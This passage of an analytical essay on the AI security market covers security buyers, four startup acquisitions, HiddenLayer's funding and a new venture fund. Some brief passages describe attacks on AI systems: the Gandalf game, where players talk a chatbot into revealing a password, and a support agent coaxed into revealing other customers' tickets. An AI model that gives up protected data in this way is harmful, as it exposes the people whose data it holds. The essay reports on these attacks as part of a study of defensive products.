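The two don't necessarily conflict. The 71%, as Upstarts Media reports it, doesn't separate agents that companies built from agents they bought, so a company that switched on an agent inside its customer service software could presumably answer yes. The survey also covered only large companies, so it provides little evidence about smaller ones. Even a random sample of about 100 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The survey does show that large companies need to secure agents now, whether they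 built or bought them.

Whether more companies build AI agents or buy them matters to security vendors. A company that builds an agent has to test it, filter its prompts and check its components, while one that buys an agent leaves much of this to the seller and mainly needs to control what the agent can access. If Haleliuk is right that buying is more common, the market should favour access control and monitoring over prompt filters.

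The survey gives this some support. When asked which AI threat would concern them most over the next 12 months, security chiefs chose access and control for agents more often than any other, but only 21% chose it. Concern also doesn't necessarily lead to spending. Nancy Wang, the technology chief of the password manager company 1Password, told Upstarts Media that the market was "still very much in exploration mode".

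Haleliuk writes little about the model supply chain. His posts from March to May 2026 discuss ordinary code libraries and outside vendors' access to a company's systems, but not tampering with models or datasets. This may be because he expects companies to buy finished agents, in which case the seller chooses the model and the libraries. Tools that inspect those components would then sell mainly to the smaller number of companies that build AI products. He may be underrating the threat, though, since an employee can add a malicious plugin to an agent the company bought.

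### Who pays

Haleliuk mostly writes as if the CISO is the buyer, but a CISO can seldom act alone. Most report to the chief information officer, who runs the systems that need fixing. Purchases that involve several departments also take longer. In an April post on infrastructure, Haleliuk says that a growing number of CISOs are taking over infrastructure teams, which should make it easier to sell products that serve both security and infrastructure. He doesn't say how many companies have done this and grants that the trend isn't universal.

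AI security often needs engineering and security teams to cooperate. A prompt filter runs inside an application that engineers built, and they will object if it slows the application down, even if the security department pays for it. At 1Password, Wang "hounded" the security team for months for permission to use Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents, which required a two-month review. A product that shortened the review would have been useful to both engineering, which wanted the agents, and security, which controlled the approval. It would also be easier to sell than a product that only warned of danger.

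Security budgets are growing, according to the Notable survey, but not fast enough to meet the demand for AI tools. Haleliuk also thinks budgets lag behind the number of systems that teams must protect. In March he said that attention was a bigger obstacle than budget, while in April he stressed that executives now scrutinise every request for money. These claims are compatible because a CISO who has to write a business case for each purchase will write only a few.

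Compliance affects these decisions even when the compliance department isn't paying. In a March post on whether companies will use AI to build their own security tools, Haleliuk argues that auditors may not accept a home-made tool as proof of control, and that insurers ask whether a company's tools are industry-recognised and maintained. He had forecast compliance demand earlier, but this form of it favours established vendors over startups.

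Haleliuk guesses that the share of companies able to build their own security products will rise from 1–2% to 4–7%, though he admits he is making the numbers up. He expects the builders to be engineering-driven technology companies. Glean, which sells AI search and assistants to businesses, fits that description. Its CISO, Sunil Agrawal, told Upstarts Media that he hires only engineers who can build their own tools, and that he wants vendors to provide connections to their products instead of fancy dashboards. Companies like Glean are awkward customers for AI security startups because they adopt agents early and have a lot to protect, but are also the most capable of building the protection themselves.

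## What happened to the early AI security startups

Investors had already funded many AI security products while security chiefs were still deciding what to buy. In *It's complicated*, published in Venture in Security, Haleliuk tried to explain why AI security companies with an early product and no material revenue were raising $50 million to $100 million.

### Why startups without revenue raised so much

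Investors normally fund a startup in stages. The first round pays for checking whether a problem is worth solving, the next for finishing the product and finding customers, and a Series A for a repeatable way of selling. A startup that misses a milestone gets no more money, so most failures cost investors little. Haleliuk wrote that AI security companies were getting through all these rounds within months and without real revenue.

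Haleliuk thought both founders and investors had their reasons. Founders couldn't know when customers would start paying, but they knew investors would eventually realise the market had no room for 50 or more "platforms", and that money would then be hard to raise. It made sense to take enough cash to last several years while investors were offering it. Investors reasoned that if AI ended up in every piece of software, the company that secured it could be worth so much that a $100 million round would look like "peanuts".

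Haleliuk also warned that having a lot of money often harms a startup. The company spends more than it needs, its founders own less of it, and it drifts further from a product that customers want. Founders with six months of cash have to find out quickly whether anyone will pay, but those with four years of cash can hire a sales team and delay finding out. After a large round, a startup also has to sell for more for the sale to be a success. Investors usually have the right to get their money back first, so the founders of a company that raised $100 million may get nothing if it sells for $90 million.

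According to Haleliuk's figures, only one of five well-known AI security startups, HiddenLayer, had raised as much as $50 million in one round when he wrote. Established vendors have since bought the other four: Robust Intelligence, Protect AI, Prompt Security and Lakera.

### Four sales

Robust Intelligence was the first of these startups to be acquired. It sold automated red teaming, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses, and a firewall that screened the model's inputs and outputs. It had raised about $44 million, some of it from Cisco, the network equipment maker. Cisco (2024) announced in August 2024 that it would buy the company and completed the purchase on 24 September.

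Forrester estimates the price of Robust Intelligence at about $500 million. Cisco gave no figure when it announced the deal, but it recorded a total price of $225 million for the two acquisitions it closed that quarter, Robust Intelligence and DeepFactor, a smaller software security company. The recorded price of Robust Intelligence was therefore less than half of Forrester's estimate. The difference may be retention pay, which accounting rules treat as wages rather than part of the purchase price when employees receive it only if they stay. If so, the estimate could be close to Cisco's total cost.

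Protect AI began with tools for securing how companies build machine learning models. According to boldstart, one of its early investors, it expanded unusually soon from one product to several, including a model scanner, a red-teaming tool and protection for AI applications while they run. It raised about $108 million, including a $60 million round reported by The CyberWire. Palo Alto Networks, a large firewall vendor, announced in April 2025 that it would buy Protect AI and closed the purchase on 22 July. It paid $634.5 million, according to its *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025).

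Forrester had put that price at $650 million and VentureBeat at $700 million. Palo Alto Networks also gave Protect AI's staff $106.5 million in share awards but counted only $27.1 million of that in the price. Adding the rest brings the total to about $714 million, which explains VentureBeat's higher figure.

Prompt Security started in August 2023, raised $23 million and grew to 50 people. Its product detected which AI tools employees were using, removed sensitive data from their prompts, and screened a company's own AI applications for prompt injection. SentinelOne, which mainly protects laptops and servers, announced in August 2025 that it would buy the startup. SiliconANGLE's *SentinelOne acquires AI security startup Prompt Security* (2025) cited a newspaper report that put the price at $250 million to $300 million. According to SentinelOne's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with US regulators,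 the deal closed a month later for about $180 million.

Lakera followed in September. Purushotham (2025), in *Congratulating Lakera on its recent acquisition*, attributes Lakera's lead in filtering prompts to its own training data, much of which came from Gandalf, an online game in which players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a password. Purushotham heads Citi Ventures, which had invested in Lakera, but the advantage is plausible because a filter learns from examples of attacks and the game was a cheap way to collect them. Lakera had raised about $30 million. Calcalist estimated that Check Point, another firewall vendor, was paying $300 million for it. Check Point (2026) later reported paying about $190 million in net cash, which presumably excludes the cash Lakera held.

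| Startup | Buyer | Raised | Sale announced | Months after ChatGPT's release | Reported price | Disclosed price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | about $44M | August 2024 | 21 | about $500M | at most $225M |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | about $108M | April 2025 | 29 | $650M–$700M | $634.5M |
| Prompt Security | SentinelOne | $23M | August 2025 | 32 | $250M–$300M | about $180M |
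| Lakera | Check Point | about $30M | September 2025 | 34 | $300M | about $190M |

Three of the four buyers disclosed prices far below those the press had reported, so using the press figures overstates how valuable the field has become. The sales were still good outcomes, since each startup except perhaps Robust Intelligence sold for at least five times what it had raised. Prompt Security, which raised the least, had the highest multiple, at nearly eight. That fits Haleliuk's warning about early money, though four companies are too few to prove it.

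### HiddenLayer

HiddenLayer started in 2022 and raised $50 million in September 2023, the kind of large early round that Haleliuk worried about. At the time it sold a scanner for AI models and a tool that monitored them for attacks. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that it had nearly quadrupled its staff in a year and claimed Fortune 100 customers, so it probably had some revenue.

HiddenLayer was still independent three years later. On 2 September 2026 it announced a $100 million Series B led by Delta-v Capital (HiddenLayer, 2026), which brought its total funding to over $155 million, according to SecurityWeek's *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*. Its newest products monitor AI agents, including coding agents, as they work and stop them if an attacker takes control. Hardly any companies used such agents when HiddenLayer raised its first large round. The founders Haleliuk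 described wanted enough money to wait for the market to take shape, and this seems to have worked for HiddenLayer.

It is hard to tell how well it worked. HiddenLayer reports that its annual recurring revenue grew more than tenfold over the past year and that it signed more than 50 new customers. It doesn't give the revenue itself, which could have grown from $500,000 to $5 million or from $5 million to $50 million. Wiz disclosed its annual recurring revenue when it was younger than HiddenLayer is now. In August 2022, about two and a half years after it started, Wiz announced that it had reached $100 million.

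One of HiddenLayer's customers is a leading model maker with more than 700 million weekly users, so at least one such company chooses to buy some of its protection rather than build all of it. But model makers can also acquire AI security startups. According to The CyberWire, OpenAI has agreed to buy Promptfoo, which makes tools for fixing weaknesses in AI systems during development.

### The sales came early

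All four startups had agreed to sell by September 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release, which is shorter than the lag Haleliuk describes as usual. In cloud security, by contrast, Palo Alto Networks bought Evident.io and RedLock in 2018, about 14 years after Amazon launched its first public cloud service.

Counting from ChatGPT's release exaggerates the contrast, because Robust Intelligence and Lakera both existed before it and worked on older kinds of machine learning. Robust Intelligence sold about five years after its founding, and Prompt Security sold after two. Among cloud security startups, Evident.io sold after about five years and RedLock after three. AI security startups weren't much younger than cloud security startups when they sold, but their founders started them much sooner after the technology appeared.

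Three of the four AI security startups sold for the modest prices Haleliuk expects pioneers to fetch, while Protect AI sold for more. Wiz started two years after the cloud pioneers sold, so its AI equivalent might have started around the time of the AI deals or might not exist yet.

Axios' *Cybersecurity's new race* (2026) describes startups at the March RSAC conference competing to become the CrowdStrike or Wiz of AI security. Dimitri Zabelin, an analyst at PitchBook, told Axios that incumbents knew they had to adapt or smaller AI-native companies would have a "very unique window" to enter the market.

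The incumbents have responded by buying faster. In *Cybersecurity Capital Markets in 2026*, McAlpine (2026) counts 12 acquisitions of AI security companies in the first quarter of 2026 and five more in April, compared with ten in all of 2025. McAlpine runs a firm that advises on such deals and has an interest in announcing that "the buying window has officially opened", but salesmanship alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

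### What an acquisition can show

The buyers have mostly built the startups' products into their own. SentinelOne is adding Prompt Security to Singularity, the platform that protects its customers' laptops and cloud systems. Palo Alto Networks finished merging Protect AI into its Prisma AIRS product in October 2025, three months after the deal closed. Cisco planned to add Robust Intelligence's technology to its security and networking products, and has also built a separate product, Cisco AI Defense, around it. Check Point turned Lakera's Zurich office into its research centre for AI security, then bought Cyata, which finds the AI agents running inside a company.

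A customer can now get prompt filtering from a vendor it already pays, which suggests that prompt filtering is a feature rather than a category of its own. But a category can also consolidate through acquisitions. Google completed its $32 billion purchase of Wiz in 2026, and nobody concludes from this that cloud security was only ever a feature. Wiz, however, had become a very large business before it was sold. The four AI startups together sold for at most $1.23 billion, less than 4% of the price of Wiz.

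It would help settle the matter if companies set aside money only for AI security, if the products brought in substantial revenue of their own, or if an independent company grew large by selling them. HiddenLayer may be such a company, but confirming that would require a revenue figure.

The buyers' accounts offer a clue about the startups' revenue, because an acquirer has to divide the price among the things it bought, including customer relationships. Palo Alto Networks paid $634.5 million for Protect AI and assigned $70 million of that to technology and $515.8 million to goodwill, the part of the price that no identifiable asset accounts for. It attributed the goodwill mainly to the staff and to the benefits it expected from adding the technology to its own platforms. It assigned nothing to customer relationships. In the same financial year, it paid $1.1 billion for IBM's QRadar business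 and assigned $464 million of that to customer relationships. Cisco assigned only $12 million to the customer relationships of Robust Intelligence and DeepFactor combined.

So the buyers were paying mostly for engineers and for technology they could sell to their own customers, and very little for the startups' existing sales. This slightly favours the feature view. But Palo Alto Networks had valued three earlier startups the same way, including the secure browser maker Talon, so the pattern may only reflect how it buys young companies. The valuations also don't show how well the products have sold since. Cisco's accounts don't show this either, because they combine all security revenue into one figure, which was $2 billion in the quarter when it bought Robust Intelligence.

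### Golan's case for a category

Itamar Golan, who co-founded and ran Prompt Security, rejects the feature view. In an interview with VentureBeat after the sale, he said he had set out from the first day to build a category. He thought selling "just" protection against prompt injection or data leakage was a dead end, so he presented the product as a control layer that governs how a company's people, applications and agents use language models. He argued that this let him create a new budget instead of competing for an existing one, charge platform prices, and deal with CISOs as a strategic supplier.

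Golan's best evidence is an incident at a large, highly regulated company that he doesn't name. The company had a web firewall, cloud security checks, regular red teaming and a careful development process when it launched an AI support agent for its customers. Within weeks, a user with no technical skill got the agent to reveal other customers' support tickets. The company's existing tools didn't stop the attack because it consisted of ordinary sentences sent through a channel the company had opened on purpose. If the story is accurate, it is a good reason to think AI applications need a new kind of protection.

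They don't necessarily need a new kind of company. A firewall vendor can add a prompt filter, and SentinelOne added one by buying Golan's company. Golan also undercut his point about budgets in the same interview, when he said that the most successful CISOs get approval for these products by presenting them as an extension of existing data protection duties and not as "an experimental budget line". Those CISOs were in effect getting the money by arguing that AI security was not a new category.

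Golan may still have been right about strategy, because a startup that calls itself a platform can ask for more money from customers, investors and eventually a buyer, whether or not the category exists. His account of what customers liked also supports Haleliuk's advice to founders. Many customers took notice when they discovered dozens of unapproved AI services in use, but Golan thought it was equally important that the product removed sensitive data from prompts so that employees could keep working.

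### Which parts are still open

Incumbents have absorbed some parts of security for AI and not others, so a single answer may not fit the whole field. The AI Defense Matrix Catalog, a public list of products that protect AI systems, had 239 entries in 2026. It sorts them by what they protect and by what they do, such as preventing, detecting or recovering from an attack.

Established vendors quickly covered whatever resembled something they already secured, so startups have little room in those areas. Snyk and Checkmarx scan AI-written code like any other code, BigID and Cyera protect training data, and Wiz and Tenable already check the cloud infrastructure that AI runs on.

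Startups and incumbents still compete in four areas: the data that passes through a running AI system, the tools that connect and direct agents, the identities and permissions of agents, and the models themselves. The five startups all worked in these areas, which may be why incumbents bought companies there instead of extending their own products. But these areas are crowded. Nearly half of the products in the catalogue are meant to protect prompts and other data in a running system, and a startup that filters prompts now has over a hundred rivals. Only nine products help a company respond to an attack on its AI, and only two help it recover. These gaps could be an opportunity, but response and recovery depend heavily on people and are harder to sell as software.

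Mike Privette, who tracks investment in security companies, looked at three years of funding and also sees incumbents absorbing the startups. AI security accounted for 9% of security deals but only 3% of the money, so the average AI round was about a third the size of the average security round. The huge rounds that Haleliuk described were therefore exceptional. Privette's total includes AI for security as well as security for AI, so the share that went to companies like Lakera was even smaller. He compares the pattern to cloud security, where incumbents also absorbed many startups. Wiz came out of that market too, which makes the comparison less discouraging for founders.

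### The Cognition fund

Some investors still expect AI to produce an equivalent. In August 2026 Elia Zaitsev, CrowdStrike's chief technology officer, was leaving after 13 years to start a venture firm called Cognition with former colleagues Gur Talpaz and Tayler Sipperly. According to Axios' *CrowdStrike's CTO is leaving to launch an AI-cyber fund*, they hope to raise $170 million and make three or four investments a year, averaging $6 million in seed rounds and $15 million in Series A rounds. They are looking for the rare technical team that can build the next broad security platform. Talpaz argues that AI security didn't exist five years ago and that companies now need a new set of tools for it.

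The founders know how large security vendors choose acquisitions, because Talpaz and Sipperly used to work on them at CrowdStrike. But their bet could make sense even if they think a new platform is unlikely. If the fund ended up with 10% of one company that sold for as much as Wiz did, its share would be $3.2 billion, almost 19 times what the fund hopes to raise. Even with a one in ten chance of this, the bet would be worth $320 million on average, nearly twice the fund's target. Haleliuk explains the 2023 rounds the same way, saying the possible return is so large that investors can expect to be wrong most of the time.

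They can also make money without finding a platform. Talpaz and Sipperly cite SGNL, an identity security startup, as a success from their previous fund. They backed it at a valuation of $105 million, and CrowdStrike bought it for $740 million.
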